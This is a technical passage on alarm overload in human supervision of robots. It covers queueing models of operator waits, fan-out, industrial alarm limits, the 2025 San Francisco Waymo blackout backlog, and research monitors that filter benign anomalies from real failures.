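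*W* = *λ* E[*S*²] / (2(1 − *ρ*))

where E[*S*²] is the average of the squared handling time. Suppose that each of the 17 false alarms takes two minutes and the real one takes 20. The average is still three minutes, but the average wait rises from 27 minutes to 39, because other alarms pile up while the operator deals with the failure. If every alarm took exactly three minutes, the wait would be 13.5.

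The order in which the operator handles alarms also affects how long they wait. If the operator could recognise the real alarm on the panel and always took it next, that alarm would wait only until the current job ended. With the original exponential handling times, its average wait would fall from 27 minutes to about 3, and the false alarms would wait only about a minute longer. The number of alarms would stay the same, but the panel would have to show which ones are more likely to be real.

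### The cost of switching between robots

Operators have to do more than the repair in the three minutes. Lewis, Chien and colleagues point out in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* that operators must regain awareness of the situation every time they turn to a new robot. In their simulated rescue missions, an operator who saw a victim on a robot's camera had to find the robot on a map and work out which way it was facing before marking the victim's position.

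If an operator needs an extra minute to get oriented for each three-minute alarm, the average wait at 10 alarms an hour rises from 3 minutes to 8. At 18 alarms an hour, the operator would have 72 minutes of work every hour. False alarms also take the full extra minute, because the operator has to understand what a robot is doing before deciding that nothing is wrong. The operator may then need more time to resume whatever the alarm interrupted.

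### How many robots one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, connect it with *neglect time*, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. If a robot has a neglect time *NT* and then needs the operator for an interaction time *IT*, the usual estimate is

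fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use a related equation based on a robot's activity time and its interaction time.

False alarms reduce fan-out by shortening the time an operator can leave a robot alone. Suppose a robot needs three minutes of help once every four hours. Its neglect time is 237 minutes, so one person could in principle supervise 80 robots. If its monitor also raises seven false alarms in those four hours, and each takes three minutes to check, the operator has to attend to the robot every half hour on average. The fan-out drops to 10, although the robot is as reliable as before.

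Even 10 is a maximum that assumes the robots' alarms never overlap. If each of the ten robots stops until the operator answers its alarm, and both the working periods and the handling times vary randomly, a robot waits six minutes on average before the operator gets to it. It then works only 75% of the time instead of 90%. A company that staffs its control room by the formula alone will get less work from its robots than it expects.

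Researchers are still revising the formula. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report in *Fan-Out Revisited* that their new model is more accurate than earlier ones. Time is not the only limit on an operator. Prewett, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Managing workload in human–robot interaction*, classify extra robots mainly as a demand for more frequent responses, but note that the robots may also give the operator more to look at.

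### One alarm at a time or all at once

If operators are slow to choose among waiting alarms, software could choose for them. One rule from queueing theory, *shortest job first*, clears the most jobs in a given time, assuming that operators work equally well whether they or the software choose the next alarm.

Lewis and colleagues tested this assumption with 30 people, who each supervised eight simulated rescue robots for 15 minutes at a time. The participants' main task was to mark victims on a map, and their second task was to get failed robots moving again. Each person used three kinds of panel.

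| Panel | Failures resolved | Victims missed on camera |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms shown | 17.8 | 15 |
| One alarm, shortest job first | 17.0 | 13 |
| One alarm, in order of arrival | 15.7 | 11 |

People who saw every alarm resolved the most failures but overlooked the most victims. Lewis and colleagues suggest that monitoring the alarms and choosing between them left people less attention for the search. They also suspect that people lose awareness when software sends them to a robot they did not choose. Their evidence for this is mixed. They measured awareness by how long people took to mark a victim after selecting the robot that had it in view. This time was the shortest of the three conditions in this experiment when people saw every alarm, but the longest of three in an earlier experiment, although their summary table lists it as shorter in both.

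Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) added imperfect automation to the comparison in *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*. People performed equally well whether they saw a single alarm, chosen by the shortest-job-first rule, or all current alarms. More reliable automation helped people resolve more robot failures, but the more frequent alerts also increased their workload.

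*Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller account of this work. Each of the 48 students supervised six robots, and each robot had four failures, such as a frozen camera image or a delay in the steering. The system reported 90% of the failures to some students and only 50% to others.

"Unreliable" therefore meant that the system missed failures, not that it raised false alarms. The results still show how alarms can interfere with an operator's other work. At 90% reliability, students resolved more failures, so the robots covered more ground and their cameras showed more victims. But the students marked a smaller share of those victims than students at 50% did. The difference was clearest among students who saw all the alarms, and Chien and colleagues think the constant requests used up the attention these students needed for the search.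 These students also reported the highest workload. Each group had only about 12 students, and several of these differences are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Every alarm in this account pointed to a real failure, so answering it at least got a robot moving again. A false alarm would take time from the search without fixing anything. Chien and colleagues leave a comparison of false alarms with misses to future work. False alarms could also change which panel is best. A panel that shows one alarm at a time hides a real failure until the operator has dealt with any false alarm ahead of it. The shortest-job-first rule could make this worse, since false alarms that take seconds to dismiss would go ahead of a serious failure that takes 20 minutes to fix.

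### Alarm limits in the process industries

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have had too many alarms for decades, and their engineers have agreed on numerical limits. The best-known guideline is Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), which first appeared in 1999 and whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). A formal standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009.

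According to ABB, a maker of industrial control systems, EEMUA's benchmarks are less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson, another maker, reports that under the guidelines, 12 alarms an hour is the most an operator can manage over the long term. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an *alarm flood*, which ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The gap between these two limits, as in hysteresis, prevents small changes in the rate from repeatedly ending and restarting a flood.

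Real plants have often exceeded these limits by a wide margin. The Energy Institute (2011) compared EEMUA's recommendations with averages from several industries.

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |

One operator who received 2,000 alarms a day would have 43 seconds for each, with no breaks and no other work.

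These limits are based more on judgement than on experiments. Emerson says they come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote the guidelines, and recommends them as a starting point. They also don't account for how long each alarm takes to handle. An operator who needs three minutes per alarm would be busy 30% of the time at six alarms an hour and 60% at 12, which is manageable. At six minutes per alarm, 12 an hour would be more than one person could handle. A team that supervises robots should therefore measure its own handling times before adopting a refinery's limit.

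The definition of an alarm may be more useful to roboticists than the numbers. IChemE defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. By that definition, a monitor should not raise an alarm for a benign anomaly, even if such alarms are rare.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. A car that was unsure could ask a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to cross, and it waited at the junction until an agent answered.

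These requests for help came from cars that had no fault. They put the same kind of load on the people who answered them as fault alarms do, but delays did more harm than they usually do with an alarm, because a robot can often keep working until someone answers the alarm.

The cars handled most of the dark signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 that day. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many requests came at once that a backlog formed.

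Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise far above their usual number and agents took longer to respond. Some cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

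Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. The company recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and Waymo notes that it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help, so the figure doesn't show how many cars the backlog delayed. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, appears to have counted stops as cars when it reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

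SFCTA reports that at least three of the Waymo cars also hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires. City dispatchers who wanted cars moved had to wait in a second queue, on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. They called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

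Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. But the two are not entirely separate, because the rule that made cars wait for an answer was part of the system's design.

### When every robot needs help at once

Waymo stated in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. The agents answer requests as they arrive rather than watching the vehicles continuously. At a city hearing two weeks later, according to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles.

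A ratio like this can work well when the cars run into trouble independently. Waymo's filing does not give the number or length of its requests, so an invented company with 3,000 cars and 70 agents can serve as an example. Each car drives for an average of an hour between requests, and each request takes an agent one minute. About 49 requests arrive each minute, and the agents can answer 70. Chance variations largely cancel out in a fleet this large, so the number of requests per minute would exceed 70 in only about two of every thousand minutes. Almost no car has to wait, even though the agents are busy 70% of the time.

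A blackout removes this protection because it affects many cars at once for the same reason. If 800 of the cars are in a city without power and each needs an answer after every six minutes of driving, the agents cannot keep up. The delay grows until cars spend so long waiting that they send fewer requests. With one shared queue, it would level off at about 14 minutes per request. About 560 of the 800 cars would then be stopped in the streets at any moment, and cars in cities with normal power would wait just as long for an answer.

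Doubling the staff to 140 would reduce the delay to less than two minutes, but on an ordinary day those agents would be busy only 35% of the time. Average demand is therefore a poor basis for staffing if a single event can multiply it, and staffing for the worst case is expensive. A single event can also multiply the alarms from ordinary robot monitors. A rainstorm can splash every lidar in a fleet within minutes, and a faulty software update can raise every robot's anomaly score overnight.

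Delays can also cause more delays. Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests may have made delays grow beyond what a shortage of agents alone would cause. He noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first. A queue that treats every car as a separate job cannot take this into account.

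Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars in it more context. Its product manager Chinmay Jain said at the hearing that cars in such a region need not contact remote staff when they meet a dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so it can react sooner than it did in December. SFCTA adds that Waymo has introduced a kind of triage for operational problems and more training for its emergency hotline staff.

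In the invented example, ending the extra requests would bring demand back to normal without new staff, but nobody would check the car's judgement at a dark signal any more. Waymo did not report in its filing how often agents had advised a car against crossing, so it is unclear how many mistakes the old checks prevented.

### Sleeping passengers in Austin

A few alarms can also be a heavy burden if each one takes a lot of work to check. When a robotaxi passenger does not get out at the end of a trip, a remote worker tries to wake them through the car's speakers and checks the interior cameras. If the passenger does not respond, company rules often require a call to 911. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* reports that Austin, Texas, recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. San Francisco had 250 in 2025,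 according to Austin officials.

Roger Patterson, a commander in Austin's ambulance service, said that only about 3% of these calls end with the passenger going to hospital. In most cases the passenger really is unresponsive, but the cause is harmless. If the remote worker cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack.

Austin's calls came about once every three days, so they would add little to a queue. The burden comes from the size of each response, which occupies crews who may be needed elsewhere. If hospital transport is a fair measure of need, the calls are worthwhile as long as the benefit of reaching one seriously ill passenger quickly outweighs the burden of about 32 needless responses. This may well be true when the passenger is having a heart attack.

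However, the company decides when to call, while the city pays for the response. The company can therefore leave most of the cost of a false alarm out of the formula for the cheapest threshold, which gives it reason to call more readily than if it paid. The Los Angeles Times article quotes Smith, a law professor, as saying that companies lose much of their incentive to act when someone else takes responsibility. The driver of an ordinary taxi can check on a passenger by shaking them awake. A robotaxi company that had to pay for each ambulance would have more reason to look for a substitute for that check, such as a sensor that detects whether the passenger is breathing.

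## Filtering anomalies by their consequences

Several robot monitors include a filter that estimates whether an anomaly threatens the task before an alarm reaches the operator. A sensor that showed whether a robotaxi passenger was breathing would serve a similar purpose. It would separate the few unresponsive passengers who need an ambulance from the many who are asleep, though it would not find more unresponsive passengers.

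### How much a filter can remove

In the invented fleet, 10 runs a day fail and 500 contain a benign anomaly, so a perfect anomaly detector raises 510 alarms a day. Suppose engineers add a filter that discards 90% of the benign anomalies but also 5% of the failures. Operators now receive an average of 50 false alarms and 9.5 true ones a day. The total falls from 510 to about 60 and precision rises from 2% to 16%, but the filter discards one failure every two days on average.

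If the filter passes on a share *k*<sub>F</sub> of the failures and a share *k*<sub>B</sub> of the benign anomalies, then

(true alarms / false alarms) after = (*k*<sub>F</sub> / *k*<sub>B</sub>) × (true alarms / false alarms) before

Here *k*<sub>F</sub>/*k*<sub>B</sub> is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, which raises the number of true alarms from one per 50 false ones to one per 5.3. For half of the alarms to be real, the ratio would have to be 50, so a filter that kept 95% of the failures could pass on only 1.9% of the benign anomalies.

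Even with a precision of only 16%, the filter greatly shortens the operators' queue. At three minutes per alarm, 510 alarms take 25.5 hours, so a control room with one operator on duty day and night would fall further behind every day. With 60 alarms arriving at random times, the average wait would be about 25 seconds.

The filter prevents 450 false alarms a day but causes an average of half a failure a day to be missed. It is therefore worth using if missing one failure does less harm than 900 false alarms, which take up 45 hours of an operator's time.

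### Judging the anomaly from images

Rolland and colleagues built a filter into FIDeL. The system's detector lost 23 points of specificity on a soldering task when they relabelled benign anomalies as normal. The detector divides each camera image into patches and finds the best-matching moment in the recorded demonstrations. If enough patches differ from that moment by more than their calibrated thresholds, FIDeL passes the case to a vision-language model, Qwen 2.5-7B.

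The model receives four inputs: a description of the task written by the user, the matching image from a demonstration, the current image, and a heatmap that marks the most unusual patches. It describes the anomaly and labels it benign or a failure. If the anomaly is benign, the robot carries on. For example, if stray screws lie beside the soldering iron, the heatmap marks them, the demonstration image shows a clear table, and the task description gives the model a basis for labeling the screws benign. Neither the detector nor the filter needs examples of failures for training.

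With the filter, FIDeL's sensitivity to failures on the soldering task was 85.8% and its specificity was 74.8%, so it missed about one in seven of the observations that showed a failure and still flagged a quarter of those that did not. In one run that Rolland and colleagues plot in detail, the filter removed many false alarms but discarded a few real failures.

These percentages count single observations, so they do not measure how often FIDeL would interrupt an operator. The flagged quarter of observations could be concentrated in about a quarter of the runs or spread across all of them.

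Rolland and colleagues' recordings also include BotFails, a set of ten household and industrial tasks in which people steered a robot arm by hand. FIDeL's accuracy in identifying failures there was 17 points higher than that of existing methods. But its detector ranked abnormal images above normal ones less reliably than on the soldering task, scoring 70.5% compared with 86.7%. Guessing would score 50%. A filter cannot recover anomalies that the detector misses, because it never receives them. For instance, the detector may miss a robot pressing the right buttons in the wrong order, because each image can look normal on its own.

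### Scoring only the relations that matter

Schneider and colleagues decide what is relevant before the robot starts work. Their system, RAFAIL, uses a depth camera to locate the objects in a task and examines them in pairs, such as the gripper and a cup, or the cup and a bowl. Each pair *k* has its own novelty score *s<sub>k</sub>* and calibrated threshold *t<sub>k</sub>*. It also has an importance *r<sub>k</sub>* between 0 and 1, which changes as the task progresses. RAFAIL raises an alarm if, for any pair,

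*s<sub>k</sub>* > *t<sub>k</sub>* and *r<sub>k</sub>* > 0.5

An unrelated object in the background belongs to no pair, so it has no score of its own. The cup can also be in an unusual position relative to the bowl without consequence while the gripper is still reaching for the cup.

A vision-language model compares pairs of short image sequences from successful demonstrations and ranks them by importance. A small network learns from these rankings and assigns importance values to all the demonstrations. The robot's policy is then trained to predict these values as it works, so the vision-language model does not run during the task.

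Schneider and colleagues trained the system on 12 demonstrations of each of three tasks: placing an object in a bowl, setting a fallen cup upright, and pouring a ball from a cup into a bowl. They tested it on 178 runs of a real arm, with the objects in varied positions and unrelated objects in the background. The arm failed in 135 runs and succeeded in 43. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

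| How RAFAIL uses importance | False alarms in 43 successes | Failures caught out of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 30 | 116 |
| Ignores pairs below 0.5 | 5 | 79 |
| Multiplies each score by the importance | 0 | 51 |

The 0.5 cut-off removed 25 of the 30 false alarms but also discarded 37 of the 116 failures the system would otherwise have caught. A filter with the same rates would reduce the fleet's alarms from 510 to about 90 a day but miss three more failures a day. Its precision would be less than 8%, half that of the invented filter.

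The benefit also varied between tasks. In the pouring task, the cut-off removed no false alarms and lost five detections. In the upright-cup task, the version without importance flagged all 60 runs, so almost any way of suppressing alarms would have looked useful. The overall false-alarm rate of 11.6% is based on five runs, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 25%.

Selecting the relevant objects in advance also creates blind spots. Schneider and colleagues expect RAFAIL to miss failures that involve objects outside its list, contact forces that do not change the visible geometry, or small errors in position. For example, a person's hand in the workspace might not belong to any pair, whether it was harmless or about to knock over the cup.

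### Requiring two signals to agree

An unfamiliar scene may be harmless if the robot's policy still produces a clear course of action. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a monitor called FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

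FIPER measures unfamiliarity by comparing the outputs of two neural networks. One has fixed, random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's outputs for observations from successful runs. The outputs are therefore nearly the same for familiar observations and usually differ more for unfamiliar ones.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER makes the policy propose many movements for the same moment. It sorts the predicted gripper positions into small cells of space and calculates their entropy,

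*E* = −Σ *p<sub>c</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>c</sub>*

where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of proposals in cell *c*. If 16 of 32 proposals go to one cell on the left of an obstacle and 16 to one on the right, the entropy is only 1 bit, because the policy has two clear options. If all 32 land in different cells, it is 5 bits. The variance could be larger in the first case, so it would be a misleading measure of doubt.

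FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a recent stretch of the run and raises an alarm when both totals exceed their thresholds at the same time. Römer and colleagues calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Their test runs included changes such as blocks of a different size or a rotated rope.

| Task | Test runs | Successes with a false alarm | Failures missed |
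|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 43% | 25% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 38% | 16% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 300 | 56% | 2% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 20 | 30% | 0% |
| Pushing a chair | 20 | 7% | 0% |

On average across the five tasks, FIPER gave false alarms in 35% of successful runs and missed about 9% of failures. When either signal alone was enough to raise an alarm, it missed almost no failures but gave false alarms in 95% of successful runs.

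Much of the benefit seems to come from the uncertainty signal. When Römer and colleagues used it alone, it flagged 44% of successful runs and caught about as many failures as the two signals combined. Adding the novelty signal barely changed the false-alarm rate in the three simulated tasks. Three-quarters of the average improvement came from the chair task, which had only 20 runs.

The overall results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across the same five tasks. The threshold type they chose has no guaranteed false-alarm rate. With conformal thresholds, the false-alarm rate fell to 13–16%, but FIPER missed 28–41% of failures.

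Schneider and colleagues ran FIPER on their own 178 runs to compare it directly with RAFAIL. FIPER caught either 6 or 14 of the 135 failures, depending on how they condensed the policy's internal signals, and raised no more than two false alarms. The uncertainty signal alone caught 63 failures and raised seven false alarms. Their policy lacks the compact scene summary that FIPER's novelty signal normally uses, so they had to adapt FIPER, which may partly explain why it caught so few failures. The result still illustrates the risk of requiring both signals to agree, because the combination cannot catch more failures than the weaker signal does.

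### Classifying failures directly

*Guardian* describes a model that judges whether a step in a task succeeded or failed, rather than looking for anomalies. It receives a description of the task and the current step, along with camera images from before and after that step, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A fly on the table should not change the verdict unless the model mistakes it for part of the task.

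Such a model needs failures to learn from, and the researchers produced them by altering successful demonstrations. In simulation, they changed the robot's movements, such as by keeping the gripper open when it should have closed. For real recordings, they kept the images and often changed the instruction so that the movement no longer matched it. This method produces thousands of failures without damaging a robot, although real failures may look different.

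Across four test sets with about 2,300 examples of completed steps, the model flagged 9% of the successful steps and missed 24% of the failed ones. About 2,000 of these examples came from the process that generated the training data, but involved tasks or surroundings that were new to the model. The test sets do not label benign anomalies separately, so the 9% does not measure how well the model ignores them. It is also not comparable with the other systems' false-alarm rates, because the tasks differ and FIDeL's rates are per observation, while RAFAIL's and FIPER's are per run.

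The rarity of failures also remains a problem. If the model checked every run once at these error rates, operators would receive about 900 false alarms a day and 7.6 true ones, many more alarms than the perfect anomaly detector would send without a filter. If the model checked only the 510 runs with an anomaly, operators would receive about 45 false alarms and the same 7.6 true ones, provided its error rates were no worse in unusual scenes. Even a direct failure classifier may therefore work better as a filter than as the whole monitor.

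The researchers also tested the model on a real arm that put food in a box, arranged fruit and stacked cups. After each reported failure, the robot planned again or repeated the step, up to three times. In half the runs, a person disturbed the work by moving or swapping objects.

| Model that checks each step | Successes in 60 normal runs | Successes in 60 disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
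| The same kind of model without training on robot failures | 28 | 25 |
| *Guardian* | 44 | 38 |

The untrained model helped in disturbed runs but appeared to make normal ones worse. The researchers attribute this to its difficulty telling success from failure. A false alarm in this system makes the robot redo correct work, which can turn a success into a failure. The drop from 34 to 28 could be due to chance, but it shows why a filter that helps in disturbed runs should also be tested in normal ones.

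### Ranking warnings by risk

Risk analysis combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, which a verdict of "benign" or "failure" leaves out. An anomaly with a 2% chance of causing €50,000 of damage has an expected cost of €1,000, while one with a 50% chance of causing €100 of damage has an expected cost of €50. An operator should look at the first one sooner, even though it is much more likely to be a false alarm.

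*A Novel Warning Identification Framework for Risk-Informed Anomaly Detection* (Spahic, Hepsø and Lundteigen, 2023) separates true warnings from false ones by judging whether each detected anomaly matters for the objectives of a risk analysis. The paper demonstrates this on seismic tremor data by comparing three hazard assessment methods with the anomalies that an unsupervised detector found. The demonstration makes the approach plausible for remote industrial systems, but it does not establish how many false alarms the approach would remove from a robot's monitor.

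Organisations often simplify such rankings with a risk matrix, a table with a few categories of likelihood and severity. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) cautions that these tables can produce perverse warnings and that objective ways to evaluate the results are lacking. Suppose "likely" starts at 10% and "major" damage at €10,000. A 9% chance of losing €1 million then ranks below an 11% chance of losing €10,000, though its expected cost is about 80 times as high. The paper proposes generating warnings from probability forecasts of severity or impact. For a robot, these forecasts need much the same scarce data on failures and costs as the formula for the cheapest threshold.

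Ranking anomalies has one advantage over discarding them, because low-ranked anomalies stay on the list, where an operator with time to spare can still check them. Ranking a failure too low therefore delays the response but does not necessarily hide the failure. However, ranking does not shorten the list, and if the operator never reaches the bottom, the anomalies there are in effect discarded.

### Delay and computing cost

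FIDeL monitors the robot in two stages. A fast detector runs all the time, and a slower model runs only when the detector flags something. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues proposed a similar division in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024). In their design, a language model decides whether the robot should act on an anomaly, and the robot's controller keeps safe fallback manoeuvres available until the decision arrives. Sentinel, one of the systems Rolland and colleagues compared with FIDeL, runs two checks in parallel. One measures whether the policy's successive plans are consistent, and the other uses a vision-language model to judge the images. Each check can catch failures that the other misses, but both also have to run on cases that look normal.

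Judging only the anomalies can take far less computing time than judging the scene at regular intervals. The model in *Guardian* took 4.3 seconds per judgement on an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre processor. If each of the fleet's 10,000 daily runs lasts one minute and such a model judges the scene every five seconds, the 120,000 judgements would take 143 hours of computing, enough to keep six processors busy day and night. Judging each of the 510 anomalies once would take 37 minutes.

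That saving depends on the detector raising fairly few false alarms. Rolland and colleagues warn that their language model takes a lot of computation to run and that too many false alarms would slow the system down, but they give no figure for the delay. Shorter answers are one remedy. A version of the *Guardian* model that learned from written reasoning but gave only its verdict took 0.68 seconds, and its accuracy on completed steps was 81% instead of 83%. RAFAIL doesn't use the language model during the task, but it still has to track every relevant object.

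A four-second delay adds little to the three minutes an operator needs per alarm, but it can be too long for the robot to respond in time. The arm that carried objects on a tray finished its whole movement in little more than a second, so the assessment would arrive after the object had fallen. A vehicle moving at 1 m/s would travel more than four metres.

The robot could pause until the filter's output arrives. This would take up about 37 minutes of robot time a day across the fleet, a small loss if stopping is safe. But pausing cannot help when the filter's output depends on the result of an action. The *Guardian* model compares images from before and after a step, so it can detect spilled coffee only after the spill.

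### Errors shared by detector and filter

A filter that comes after a detector can discard alarms but not add any. If the detector flags 95% of failures and the filter passes on 95% of those, the system catches about 90%. Engineers therefore need to measure how often the filter discards failures that the detector flagged. A test on obvious staged failures could make the filter look safer than it is.

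Two checks also remove fewer false alarms when the same harmless events trigger both. Suppose each flags 10% of successful runs. If their errors are independent, both will flag only 1% of successful runs. If they respond to exactly the same harmless events, both will flag the same 10%, and the second check will remove no false alarms. FIPER's two signals are partly linked because both depend on the part of the policy that interprets the camera images. Unusual lighting could therefore make the scene look unfamiliar and the proposed movements erratic.

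Shared information can also hide a real failure. FIDeL's filter relies on the detector for both the heatmap and the matching demonstration image. If a fly lands on the table just as the soldering iron slips, a heatmap that highlights the fly could lead the language model to dismiss the whole anomaly. In RAFAIL, the policy that controls the robot also estimates which relations matter. If the policy has lost track of the task, it might give low importance to the relation that is going wrong, which would suppress an alarm the operator needs.

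Longer reasoning does not necessarily correct such errors. *Guardian* reports a manual check of 300 of the model's judgements from three test sets. The verdict always agreed with the written analysis, but between 68% and 93% of the wrong verdicts began with a wrong description of the images. A convincing explanation may therefore only repeat the model's misreading of the images.

A filter that reads a different kind of sensor would share fewer of these errors, but it would miss other faults. For example, a force sensor in the gripper can detect that a cup has slipped, but not whether the robot put it on the right plate.

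## Learning from operators' dismissals and showing confidence

Each time operators check an alarm, they find out whether it needed action. A monitor can store that answer and use it to filter later alarms. The loop that Gupta and colleagues proposed runs as follows:

1. The monitor shows the operator every alarm and stores the readings that triggered it.
2. The operator either dismisses the alarm or acts on it.
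3. A simple model learns from these responses which alarms the operator dismisses.
4. When a new alarm closely resembles dismissed ones, the monitor suppresses it.
5. The operator's responses to the remaining alarms keep updating the model.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the importance of an alert depends on the situation and the operator, so a system that learns from operators should work better than a fixed rule. In 2018 they knew of similar work in computer security but of no serious attempt in robotics. They don't specify which model to use or how certain it must be before it suppresses an alarm.

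### Re-ranking anomalies from an analyst's answers

Das, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, describe one suitable model. It starts from an isolation forest, a set of 100 decision trees that divide the data by random cuts, such as "motor current above 4 amps", until each case is alone. Unusual cases need few cuts, so they get high scores. Every box that the cuts create counts as a region, and the score of a case *x* is a weighted sum over regions:

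score(*x*) = Σ *w<sub>v</sub>* *z<sub>v</sub>*(*x*)

Here *z<sub>v</sub>* shows whether *x* lies in region *v*, and *w<sub>v</sub>* is that region's weight. All the weights start equal. The program presents the highest-scoring unlabeled case to the analyst, who labels it as a true anomaly or as nominal. The program then adjusts the weights and ranks all the cases again.

The adjustment uses *q*, the score that separates the top 3% of cases from the rest. A dismissed case with a score *s* above *q* adds a penalty of *s* − *q*, and a confirmed anomaly below *q* adds *q* − *s*. Apart from two similar terms with very little influence, the program minimises

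100 × (average penalty of confirmed cases) + (average penalty of dismissed cases) + ‖*w* − *w*<sub>0</sub>‖²

The last term keeps the weights close to their starting values *w*<sub>0</sub>, so a few answers cannot change the ranking completely. If an operator dismisses a high motor current on a slope, other high currents on slopes move down the list too. A high current on a level floor shares fewer regions with the dismissed case, so it keeps more of its score.

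Das and colleagues tested the method on eight data sets, including medical records and network attacks, in which 0.9 to 7% of cases were true anomalies. A simulated analyst examined 60 or 100 cases from each. Feedback never reduced the number of true anomalies found, usually increased it significantly, and sometimes doubled it. For example, if an analyst examining 60 cases finds 30 true anomalies instead of 15, the number of false alarms per true anomaly falls from three to one.

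The simulated analyst was always right, unlike real operators. The method also ranks a fixed collection of cases, whereas a robot's monitor has to decide about each alarm as it arrives. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to data that arrive continuously and adds a check for drift, a gradual change in what normal data look like. Its example is logins outside office hours, which may no longer be worth reporting once staff work from home. An operator's dismissals can also go out of date, for example when a robot's harmless vibration becomes a sign of wear.

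### Robots that learn from interventions

Several later robot systems learn from operators' takeovers rather than their dismissals. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023), an operator watches the robot throughout its first round of work and takes over whenever it seems about to go wrong. The program labels the moments just before each takeover as failures, so the monitor can learn without the robot having to fail.

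In later rounds, the monitor predicts 200 possible futures, each ten steps ahead, and estimates how likely they are to end in failure. It alerts the operator if five of the last ten states look risky, or if the predicted states are too unlike the demonstrations. If the operator then watches without taking over, that stretch of work enters the next training set labelled as normal, which has much the same effect as dismissing an alarm.

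The table shows results from the third round. Success includes tasks that the robot completed with the operator's help. ThriftyDAgger is an earlier method that also decides when to call for help. The researchers kept the number of interventions the same for both methods. The last column comes from a separate test in which an operator watched throughout. It shows the number of time steps that both the monitor and the operator flagged, divided by the number that at least one of them flagged.

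| Task | Success, Liu and colleagues | Success, ThriftyDAgger | Overlap with operator, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a nut (simulated) | 100% | 88.1% | 27.9% |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% | 31.7% |
| Packing coffee pods (real) | 92.5% | 57.5% | 20.5% |
| Assembling gears (real) | 82.9% | 70.0% | 25.5% |

The overlap between the steps flagged by the monitor and by the operator is higher than for the other methods tested but still low. If both flagged the same number of steps, they agreed on a third to a half of them. Liu and colleagues do not report what share of the calls for help were unnecessary. Only one person took part in each task, so the monitor may have learned that person's degree of caution.

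*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2024) describes a monitor whose threshold for unfamiliar scenes depends on how often people intervene. With the published constants, the threshold is about the 78th percentile of past novelty scores for a robot under constant correction and about the 94th for one that works alone. (The printed formula gives the reverse, contradicting the paper's description.) After three rounds, the robots' success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on real arms. With operators' help, it exceeded 95% in both settings, while requests for help became less frequent.

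Operators intervene less often when the robot improves, but also when they stop answering alarms. In the second case, the program would still raise the threshold as if the robot had improved, and would miss more failures. A test with five operators might not reveal this weakness in the design.

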